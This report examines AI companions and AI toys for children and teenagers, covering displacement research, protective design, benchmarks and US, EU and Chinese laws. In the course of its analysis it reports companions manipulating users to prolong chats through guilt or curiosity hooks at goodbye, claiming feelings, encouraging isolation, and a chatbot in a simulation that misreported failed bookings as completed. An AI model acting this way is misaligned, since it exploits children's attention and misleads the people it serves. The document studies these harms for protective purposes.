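In Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report*, 65% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had taken some step to manage their time. Only 21% kept devices out of bed, which would be among the most useful steps against late-night chat.

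Psychiatric Times (2026) reported a study from a sleep conference in which teenagers who used their phones more than usual before bed also used them more later that night. The study compared each teenager with themselves on other evenings, so the result can't simply reflect some of them being night owls. This suggests that phone use can lead to more phone use the same night, although a bad day could still explain both increases.

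### AI toys and pretend play

For young children, the concern is more about play than late nights. Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a screen-free soft toy that uses generative AI to hold conversations, then interviewed each child and a parent. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a three-year-old who offered Gabbo an imaginary present. The toy replied, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject.

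Pretend play depends on both players treating imaginary things as real. Gabbo's reply contradicted the game, so at that moment it was a worse play partner than a silent toy. A parent would probably have asked what was inside. An ordinary teddy bear would have said nothing, so the child could have decided that the bear loved it.

Gabbo also worked poorly when more than one person was playing. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and did not respond to children who interrupted it. Dezeen (2026) reports that the researchers repeatedly saw it block social and pretend play. A toy that works properly with only one person at a time could give a child a reason to play alone.

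A toy might also displace comfort from an adult. When a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered that it was "a happy little bot". Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of a grown-up and get no comfort from either.

The study shows how well these children played with Gabbo, but not what Gabbo would replace at home. The children were meeting it for the first time, and the researchers didn't compare it with an ordinary soft toy. A child who used Gabbo in place of a tablet might talk and pretend more than before. Some of the early-years practitioners the researchers consulted thought such toys could eventually help with language.

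Better software could fix the toy's response to the present. Fluffo, the red panda in the study of five- and six-year-olds, already made up stories with children. But a toy that plays well could displace more of a child's other activities than a toy that plays badly. A child will probably lose interest in a toy that keeps refusing her presents, while one that always suggests what to do next might take time from games with her brother and do more of the inventing itself. A good score for pretend play in a product test is therefore weak evidence of how much a toy displaces.

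How a toy responds when a child wants to stop matters more directly. In its 2025 *Trouble in Toyland* report, the American consumer group PIRG found that some of the AI toys it tested acted dismayed when the tester had to leave. Such a reaction can discourage a child from leaving to do something else.

Companions can crowd out teenagers' creative hobbies or encourage them. Namvarpour and colleagues found teenagers who had given up hobbies in 16 of the 318 Reddit posts. One had stopped drawing and writing fan fiction because they were using all their ideas in chats with a bot. In another ten posts, teenagers described Character.AI as a creative outlet, and one was drawing a manga based on a story they had developed with it. Role-play with a character is also a form of play. A teenager who role-plays instead of writing stories alone may get less practice at inventing what happens next, but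 may also write more.

### What friends teach by being difficult

Suppose the girl forgets Ella's birthday, and Ella is angry. They disagree about whether it matters, and neither can order the other to drop it. Jean Piaget argued in the 1930s that children learn to see another point of view partly through such disputes with their equals. The girl sends a message, but Ella is at her grandmother's and doesn't answer until the next day. The girl learns to put up with not knowing, and that silence isn't always rejection. When she apologises, she learns that a friendship can survive a quarrel.

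An AI companion offers less practice at all of this. It answers within seconds, usually agrees and is always available. Ganesh Nair, 18, told CBS News, "When you're talking to AI, you are always right." He became uneasy after a friend had a chatbot write the message that ended a two-year relationship, sparing himself the hardest part of the conversation.

In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, a review of companions and boys for the American Institute for Boys and Men, Gill argues that relationships without friction could delay practice with discomfort and boundaries. Gill also sees a possible benefit, since boys could use a companion to rehearse an apology where a mistake has no consequences. Rehearsal can help a boy work out what to say and find the courage to say it, but it can't prepare him for everything a hurt friend might say. The companion adds to his practice if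 he goes on to apologise, but replaces it if he feels better after rehearsing and never speaks to his friend.

A companion might also make it harder for a child to repair a friendship after a conflict, even if it takes no time away from the friendship. Nagata and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single exchange with a flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. The participants were adults, but a teenager who reacted the same way would find it harder to apologise.

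Nagata and colleagues also cite a simulation in which 90% of the companions and emotional-support chatbots tested supported a depressed adolescent's plan to isolate themselves and talk only to AI companions. The adolescent was fictional, so the simulation doesn't show whether a real teenager would have followed the plan.

Most children still get plenty of social practice away from an AI companion. A girl who chats with one for 45 minutes in the evening has usually spent the day with classmates who interrupt her, disagree with her and keep her waiting, so the nightly chat alone would not cost her her social skills. The worry is greater for a child who uses the companion to avoid the conversations she finds hard, even if her total use is low.

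### What trials with adults found

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published one of the largest trials of how chatbots affect social life. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

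The first version of their paper reported some benefits from voice, which faded with heavy use. The revised version found no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers had not randomised how much people used it, so heavy use may have displaced time with friends, or people with fewer friends may have had more time and reason to chat. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

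In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the trial, reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is a reason not to assume that whatever a companion replaces is healthier.

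Among people given the companion, those who wanted more social connection tended to see it as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This pattern did not appear in the group that played word games. The same companion may therefore affect two users differently, even if the average effect is zero. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with British adults likewise found that making a chatbot more relationship-seeking did not detectably change loneliness.

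These results count against the idea that a few weeks of ordinary use makes most adults lonelier. They are much weaker evidence about displacement, because the daily sessions were short. If a quarter of a five-minute chat would have gone to friends, the person loses 75 seconds a day with them. A teenager who chats for three hours a day could lose much more, but a trial that assigned children to chat that long would be hard to justify.

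Observational studies can include heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower wellbeing, and that less interaction with people accounts for the link. Displacement would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. For example, someone who moves to a new town may see fewer people and talk to a companion more, without either change causing the other.

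Early results about a new technology may not last. Nagata and colleagues draw on social displacement theory and cite a 1998 study by Robert Kraut and colleagues that linked home internet use to less social involvement. When Kraut's team followed up many of the same people a few years later, most of the negative effects had faded. By then, more of their friends and relatives were online. An AI companion doesn't become more useful for reaching friends as more people use it, so there is less reason to expect the same recovery.

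### Do lonely children seek out companions?

Much of the evidence about minors fits the view that loneliness precedes chatbot use. The studies of Danish and Chinese adolescents described earlier suggest that distress draws teenagers to chatbots. In the Chinese study, the desire for social connection and the desire for escape both helped explain the link between distress and chatbot use. Gill cites a British survey in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person, twice the share among other children.

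Some of the Reddit posts suggest that friends can also displace a companion. Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers often used companions less, or stopped, when their relationships with real people picked up again. One had started using Character.AI after a break-up. For teenagers like these, a companion may fill a gap for a few months without having caused it. But 24 posts were about lost relationships and growing isolation, including one by a teenager who had stopped replying to the friend who introduced them to the app.

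Companions can also supplement friendship. Most teenage users in the 2025 American survey spent more time with friends than with companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of an online community, cites research, not specific to minors, in which companions reduced loneliness and prompted contact with other people. Social use may also be too rare in some places to displace much friendship. In *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, about three quarters of the students had used generative AI, mainly for schoolwork, and few used it socially. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rest lacked access or weren't interested.

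Separating these explanations would need studies that follow the same minors over time and record each day when they chat, how they sleep and whom they see. Nagata and colleagues describe long-term evidence on adolescents as especially limited and call for studies that track use at particular times, including bedtime. Daily records could show whether minors start chatting more before or after they begin seeing less of their friends.

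Even if loneliness usually comes first, displacement can follow. By the sum at the start of this section, a boy who has no friends and spends his evenings with an AI companion loses no time with friends. But he might have joined the chess club if his evenings had been duller, because an app that makes loneliness easier to bear can also make it easier to put off looking for friends. For another boy, that comfort might be what gives him the confidence to join, yet the number of minutes recorded would be the same for both.

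## Protective design and whether it works

Companies can respond to these problems by changing what they train a companion to do, or by limiting what it says and when a child can use it. The main proposals are:

| Design change | Problem it addresses | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the child's stated aim or later wellbeing | Training for messages favours replies that hold a child who wanted to stop | The company scores whether a session helped, whatever its length |
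| Accept a goodbye at once | Farewells that play on guilt or curiosity | The companion answers "goodnight" briefly, with no question or hint |
| Natural stopping points | The conversation never ends by itself | Stories come in chapters, with a suggestion to stop after each |
| Quiet hours and break reminders | Lost sleep | The app closes at set times or suggests a pause |
| No claims of need or love | False beliefs, and a sense of duty to the companion | Training and filters remove such lines |
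| Limits on memory and notifications | Attachment, and unplanned returns | The company stores less and sends fewer messages |
| Prompts towards people offline | Lost practice at friendship | The companion suggests talking to a friend or parent |
| Parental controls | A child may not see the risks or manage to stop | A parent sets hours, switches off features and receives alerts |

### What researchers have tested

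Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI from 2019 to 2026. They matched the risks in each study to any countermeasures and recorded whether researchers had proposed, built or evaluated each one. For most risks, researchers had only proposed countermeasures. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. For example, a filter might recognise 95% of goodbyes and still not help children get to bed earlier.

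The review covers all kinds of AI, including classroom tools and child-welfare software. It drew on eight computing venues, and 71 of the 100 studies came from a single conference, so it could have missed trials in medical or psychology journals. It also couldn't include tests that companies haven't published.

### Rewarding the aim a child states

Suppose a girl tells Mira, the invented pilot, "Help me practise saying sorry to Ella, then I'm going to bed." The company awards 100 points if the session meets that aim, plus one point for each message she sends before saying goodbye. Messages after the goodbye earn nothing. Here are four ways the evening could go:

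| What Mira does | Messages before goodbye | Messages after | Aim met? | Score if every message counts | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps, then says goodnight | 12 | 0 | Yes | 12 | 112 |
| Helps, then hints at a secret | 12 | 30 | Yes | 42 | 112 |
| Drags the practice out | 40 | 0 | Yes | 40 | 140 |
| Starts a story instead | 60 | 0 | No | 60 | 60 |

If every message counts towards the score, the session in which a story made the girl forget about Ella ranks highest. Under the new score, that session ranks lowest, and the hint at a secret no longer adds to the score.

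But the hint doesn't lose any points either, so training on this score wouldn't remove a habit the companion already had. The points for earlier messages also reward dragging the practice out. The company could fix both faults by scoring only whether the session met the aim, and subtracting points if Mira tries to prolong the chat after a goodbye. It shouldn't subtract points for every later message, because a girl who came back frightened might then get the shortest possible answer.

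A harmful aim is a bigger problem. If a 13-year-old asks for help to skip meals without her mother noticing, a companion that helps her earns full marks. The company therefore needs limits that no stated aim can override. Chatbots can keep some of these limits. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie target to a tester posing as a 13-year-old, or to help her hide body-checking from her mother.

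Mira could also meet the aim by writing the apology for the girl, which would give her no practice. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on simulated users. The models offered teenagers small steps to try alone 27 percentage points less often than they offered them to adults.

Someone also has to judge whether the session met the aim. If the girl rates it on the spot, training could teach the companion to persuade her that it had helped, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Asking her the next day whether she spoke to Ella would be a better check. But many sessions have no such outcome to check, such as when a seven-year-old only wants to play with a talking fox.

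Later wellbeing would be a better measure for play and for harmful aims. But a child's mood changes for many reasons, so measuring it later would show little about which of 200 replies helped her. The measure would work better in a randomised comparison of two versions of a companion, which needs a few answers from each user instead of a label for every reply. The company would also have to protect the new sensitive data it collected about children.

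### Making it easy to leave

In the farewell audit, Flourish never pressed users to stay, which shows that a companion app can let them leave. But if a company still trains its companion to get users to send more messages, banning hooks after "goodnight" may only move them earlier. Mira, for example, could mention her secret at ten to ten, before the girl has said she is leaving. The software could also fail to recognise "mum's calling" as a goodbye.

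The rule of answering a goodbye with a quick goodnight needs an exception for safety checks, because a teenager who has described suicidal thoughts and then writes "goodbye, thanks for everything" may be in danger. This exception is easy to get wrong. Before OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT in August, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the most serious crisis prompts in Common Sense Media's tests contained a question, usually a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. After the launch, only 13% of replies contained a question, though many replies still ended with an offer to keep talking.

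Companies may have a commercial reason not to manipulate users who try to leave a conversation. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* said that learning about manipulative goodbyes had started to push them away from character chatbots. That is one person's account, and the study wasn't about minors.

Chapters give a child a place to stop, unless each one ends on a cliffhanger. An ending in which the characters carry on happily might also ease the guilt some teenagers feel about leaving. Saha and colleagues quote one who had deleted an app but still thought about its characters every day: "I feel like I abandoned them." No published trial appears to have tested chapters or prompt goodbyes with minors.

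Removing memory from AI companions might not reduce use much, since memory didn't make a chatbot more engaging over a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults. It could also do harm, because a companion without memory can't remind a girl that she wanted to stop at ten. A company could store her limits and delete her secrets, but some secrets matter for her safety. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old described hearing voices and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory.

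Notifications are easier to limit, but a chatbot can still invite users to return during a chat. ChatGPT told one tester, "whenever you drop by here, bring the weird questions."

### What companies do for minors

Some companies adapt their products for teenagers, and others exclude them. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. Anthropic restricts its chatbot, Claude, to adults, though Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) noted in March that the company relied on users to report their own age.

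OpenAI has made a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, gets this version automatically. It includes break reminders, and parents who link their account to their child's can set "Quiet Hours" and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. The company's rules forbid ChatGPT to speak romantically to these users, foster emotional dependence or suggest that it has feelings. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that the break reminders appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours.

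Common Sense Media tested these promises with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for minors.

| Safeguard | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Break reminders | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Quiet Hours | The app closed on time, but changing the device's time zone reopened it |
| No romantic or sexual role-play | ChatGPT refused open requests, but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as a partner would |
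| No implied feelings | It named a favourite colour and described things it was "especially into" |
| Alerts to parents | None from more than a dozen new accounts, despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Age estimation | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 |

The testers posed as teenagers, so the results show how the product behaved, not how it affected minors. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so any difference is hard to attribute to the teen settings.

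Some of these faults look easy to fix. The reminders seemed to track the length of a single chat, so testers who sent nearly 400 prompts in three hours across several chats saw none. OpenAI could count time across the whole account and tie Quiet Hours to the parent's clock instead of the child's device.

The claims about feelings are harder to fix because they appear throughout ordinary conversation. OpenAI had changed its written rules, but most replies to 168 prompts about growing up and relationships were much the same as before the launch. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When testers asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed but mentioned that sleep is important.

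ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when the trouble was a stranger online or harassment at a party, but rarely when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT, as in the reply about the friends. In serious mental-health conversations, the share of replies that involved a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94% after the launch. The tests can't show how many teenagers would act on the suggestion.

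The result on parental alerts is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI told Common Sense Media that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and some of the test accounts had been linked for less. But even an account that testers used for weeks produced only two alerts, although psychiatrists judged that 251 of its prompts warranted a crisis resource.

More alerts wouldn't necessarily protect teenagers better. Saha and colleagues cite research in which monitoring made teenagers feel constantly watched and damaged their trust in their parents. A teenager who expects an alert may say less. Parental controls also help only the families that use them, and a teenager can unlink from a parent's account at any time.

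### Benchmarks for companion-like behaviour

Testing one product by hand takes weeks, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or scenarios for comparing many models. In most of the benchmarks described here, another model scores the replies. An early example, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), found that replies encouraging companionship were much more common than replies setting boundaries in all the models tested.

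Some newer models do better. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models on nine rules against behaviour such as flattering users, claiming to have emotions, using tactics to prolong a chat, and offering themselves as a replacement for people. It used 969 opening messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | Checks in which it broke a rule |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
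| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

Grok went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, so companies can reduce this behaviour quickly. Greater capability didn't guarantee a better score, and giving a model more time to reason didn't help. In 53% of the checks where a user seemed to take the model for a real person, even Grok-4.7 failed to make clear that it was an AI.

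These percentages don't show how often the models break the rules in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led at least one older model to break a rule. The source data also excluded conversations identified as coming from minors, and the benchmark doesn't cover notifications or time limits.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues simulated teenagers and adults in conversations of up to six turns. The models avoided soliciting further interaction in only 1.7% of the relevant conversations. They avoided pet names in 13.3%, and replies that could encourage social isolation in 23.3%. The researchers instructed the simulated users to keep pushing when a model deflected them. This may have lowered the rates, but the researchers' test of such pressure was inconclusive.

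On average, the models behaved better with simulated teenagers than with adults, but they did worse on a few behaviours that build dependence. For example, they claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with teenagers. That gap amounts to three conversations, because each behaviour was tested in only 30 conversations per age group.

A model can disclose its limits and still compare itself favourably with human conversation. In one example, a simulated user felt that their sister hadn't listened to them, and Gemini 3.7 Flash replied that it lacked human empathy but called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation."

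In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts criticise benchmarks more broadly for simulating children unrealistically and treating refusal as the main safeguard. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) partly addresses this by using scenarios that clinicians wrote, with criteria for emotional dependence and romantic boundaries. Many benchmarks also test a general model without the character description a companion app would add, so a good score for the model behind Mira is limited evidence that Mira is safe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reported in October that no earlier benchmark had compared companion apps and general chatbots under identical conditions.

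### Would teenagers leave for less careful products?

If a careful company stops its companion from saying that it cares, isolated teenagers may move to an app whose companion still says it, and might then lose the careful company's crisis support. In Kim and colleagues' study, the adolescents who preferred a chatbot that claimed to care tended to be more anxious, so the teenagers most likely to leave may also be the ones who most need protection. Saha and colleagues warn that restricting access may not address the loneliness behind some dependence.

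Companies also have a commercial reason to worry, because removing messages that express romantic interest could reduce engagement. In the chat logs analysed for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after such messages as after others. This is only a correlation, and the study wasn't about minors.

However, most of the proposed changes don't make a companion colder. Mira can be as funny and kind as before and still accept a goodbye. Only the rule against saying she needs or loves the child restricts how she expresses affection, and she can still be warm while following it.

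Some evidence suggests that such claims aren't essential to good support. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which people aged 16 to 21 valued a mental-health chatbot for its anonymity, constant availability and lack of judgement. They caution that this research concerns chatbots built for therapy, not companions. *CompanionBench* (2026), which is designed to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, ranked models built for role-play near the bottom even though they were the most immersive.

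Quiet hours are a harder case because they remove the constant availability that these young people valued. A teenager who is alone and frightened at one in the morning may have nobody else to ask. The app could block stories during quiet hours and still offer a short safety conversation and a crisis line, though some teenagers would probably learn to use the safety conversation to get around the block.

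The objection is therefore strongest against bans and an impersonal style, and weakest against letting users leave. It is unknown how many teenagers would switch. They may not need another app, since the testers who registered as 19-year-olds kept the adult version of ChatGPT. Companies could reduce the incentive to lie about age by giving adults some of the same protections. For example, if Mira accepted everyone's goodbye at once, claiming to be 20 would not change how it responded to a 14-year-old's goodbye.

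## Laws and court cases on companions for minors

A careful company may lose teenage users to a less careful competitor, but a law can apply to both. By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS's *Supplementary Report AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature. Most of these laws regulate what a companion may say or how often it must remind a child to take a break, and few regulate engagement optimisation.

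| What the law targets | Example | Whom it binds | Status | Does it reach engagement optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 243: tell minors they are talking to AI | Companion chatbot companies | In force | No |
| Time and breaks | California's SB 1119: one hour a session and two a day by default | Companion chatbot companies that admit minors | Starts July 2027 | It limits the payoff |
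| Manipulative design | Article 5 of the EU AI Act: no harmful exploitation of a person's age | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | In force | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| Access by age | The US GUARD Act: no AI companions for minors | Companion chatbot companies | Still a bill in August 2026 | No, it keeps minors out instead |
| Liability | Product and consumer law | Companies that make or sell the product | In force | Possibly, if the design caused an injury |

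### Disclosure and break reminders

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The final text, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably includes ChatGPT as well as dedicated companion apps. The law exempts video-game characters that discuss only the game and smart speakers that don't form relationships. A talking toy that remembers its owner would probably not qualify for the speaker exemption.

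A company that knows a user is a minor must tell them that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Other states have gone further. From 1 January 2027, Washington will require companies to remind minors every hour that the chatbot is not human, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Companies will also have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, even when a user asks (Mayer Brown, 2026). This rule addresses characters like those that told a tester they were human.

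A company can follow all these rules and still train its companion to prolong conversations. A girl who chats with Mira, the invented pilot, for 45 minutes every night would never see a three-hour reminder, or even an hourly one.

### Rules against manipulative design

Earlier versions of SB 243 contained two rules on engagement that the final law omits. An early version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". By July 2025 the proposed rule was narrower. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of that version, describes a rule against "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally".

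JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after lawmakers made substantial changes at the industry's request, such as the exemptions for speakers and games. This doesn't show who removed the engagement rule. The first version would also have been hard to apply, since improving a maths tutor also encourages more use. But the July version largely fixed that problem by applying only where there was emotional manipulation.

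Washington's law requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* lists examples such as prompting a minor to return for companionship, praising them excessively and imitating a romantic partner. The law also covers simulated loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave. FPF's *The Rest of the West*, a comparison of the three western states, notes that Oregon also limits engagement techniques. Both states' laws take effect on the same day and allow private lawsuits.

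These laws would cover "Don't go, I'll be lonely." The message about the box is harder to classify because it appeals to curiosity about a story, not to the relationship. A similar hint kept adults talking longest in De Freitas's experiments, so a rule focused on emotional bonds could miss the most effective tactic.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is broader in one respect. It bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits a person's age-related vulnerability, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be an effect rather than an aim, so a company might break the rule on age even if nobody intended its reward model to exploit children.

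The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle. Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that it often excludes psychological harm, and want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation explicitly. The Act's preamble mentions psychological health and harms that accumulate over time, so the Act could cover such cases. But it would be difficult for a regulator to prove that a companion's design was likely to do significant harm, and losing 11 minutes of sleep a night might not qualify.

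In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted rules for human-like AI services that address engagement optimisation more directly. The draft barred companies from designing services to cause addiction or dependence, or to replace social contact. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. Companion services had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave.

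The ban on certain goals is the most direct of these rules, but violations are the easiest to deny, because a company can say it wanted users to be satisfied, not dependent. The rule on leaving is easier to enforce, because an inspector could type "goodnight" 200 times and read the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

### California and New York compared

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, from autumn 2026, mainly sets protective defaults that parents can change. It also lists things a companion shouldn't say. A New York law from the same season instead bans a set of features for minors outright.

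Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Californian law on 10 September. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), most of the duties take effect on 1 July 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in October and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

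No court has interpreted either law. Judging by the Californian text and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), they would probably treat some familiar cases as follows:

| Case | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't go, I'll be lonely" | Barred as a claim to emotion | Barred as a claim to emotion and an emotional appeal |
| "Wait, I never told you what was in the box" | Arguably barred as discouraging a break | Not clearly barred |
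| A 40-day streak | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mira recalls last week's quarrel with Ella | Off unless a parent allows it | Barred |
| Mira plays a human pilot in a story | Unclear, since companions may not claim to be human | Barred, even though she is fictional |
| A three-hour chat | Stopped after an hour unless a parent changes the limit | Allowed |
| Training on message counts | Not barred, but the company may be unable to use children's chats | Barred only if the resulting replies override safety guardrails |

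Of the two laws, only New York's mentions optimising for engagement. It bars replies that "optimize user engagement" in ways that "supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The qualification weakens the rule considerably, because it restricts a company less if the company has few guardrails. A hook at bedtime, such as a hint about a box, breaks the rule only if the company already has a guardrail against such hooks.

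California's rules on data may limit engagement optimisation more effectively, although they don't mention it. A company may use a child's personal information only as needed to provide or maintain what the child requested, protect users or comply with the law. The company would struggle to justify training a reward model on one child's chats to make other children talk longer. But it could train the model on adults' chats and then use it with children.

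California's time limits also reduce the reward for prolonging a chat. After an hour, Mira can't extend the session, however intriguing the box is. But the limits don't restrict the time of day, so a child could spend her whole hour after eleven at night. The daily limit covers all of one company's companions, but a child could switch to another company's app.

New York's approach is simpler and doesn't depend on parents, but it also bans harmless things. For example, a companion that speaks as a living fox who has lost his sister appears to break the rule against characters that are alive or have human emotions. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) defends the bill as a way to stop chatbots from simulating companionship through personification and emotional engagement. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*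 objected that an earlier draft also covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools. The final law exempts research and technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a tutor that can also chat is probably still covered.

The states also enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children there can also sue for some violations, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress, and a few late nights would rarely cause that.

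California also requires independent safety audits, the first by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption will probably cover many dedicated companion apps, even though engagement optimisation is best documented at one of them, Chai.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion. New Californian laws usually take effect on 1 January, so the three-hour reminder appears to lapse six months before its replacement begins.

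### Suing over a companion's design

Families and states can also use older laws not written for AI. A product has a *design defect* if its design is unreasonably dangerous, and many American courts ask whether a safer design was practical. *Failure to warn* means not telling users about a risk the company knew or should have known about. Consumer law bans *deceptive* practices, which are likely to mislead people, and *unfair* ones. Under the federal standard, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

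A design-defect claim suits engagement optimisation because it concerns how a company built its companion. A family could argue that a companion that lets users leave when they say goodbye is a safer alternative, and cite Flourish, the wellbeing app that never pressed users to stay. The lawsuit might also force the company to disclose what its reward model predicted. But the family would have to prove that the design caused the injury, which is difficult if the child was already unhappy.

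In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the platform was experimental and lacked proper guardrails. Other families later made similar claims, including that the app's design made their children dependent on it and isolated them.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in chats. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. No court therefore decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

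The parents of Adam Raine, after whom California named its law, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death by suicide at 16. Their claims include design defect and failure to warn, and they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence and contributed to his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility. A California State Senate statement presents "coaching by ChatGPT" as fact, but it is the family's allegation.

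State attorneys general don't have to wait for an injured family to sue. Their cases differ in how closely they concern engagement:

| Lawsuit | Main allegation | Does it concern engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah v. Snap, June 2025 | My AI is part of a service that harms young users | Partly |
| Kentucky v. Character.AI, January 2026 | Deceptive, addictive design hooks minors | Yes |
| Pennsylvania v. Character.AI, May 2026 | A character called Emilie posed as a "Doctor of Psychiatry" | No |
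| Florida v. OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's clinical expertise and accuracy | No |

Claims like Pennsylvania's are easier to prove than Kentucky's, because a transcript can show that a character called itself a doctor. Kentucky would need evidence about how the company designed its product and how that design affected children. Even if Kentucky wins, the company's bankruptcy may make a penalty hard to collect.

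Regulators can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test companions, limit harm to minors and make money from engagement. The answers could provide the internal evidence that researchers lack, but the FTC took almost four years to publish its report on a similar inquiry into social media.

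In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four companion companies, including Character.AI and Chai, requiring them to explain how they protected children. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million in May 2025 for poor age checks and for lacking a legal basis to use people's data. The fine did not concern the companion's effect on its users.

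### Keeping minors out

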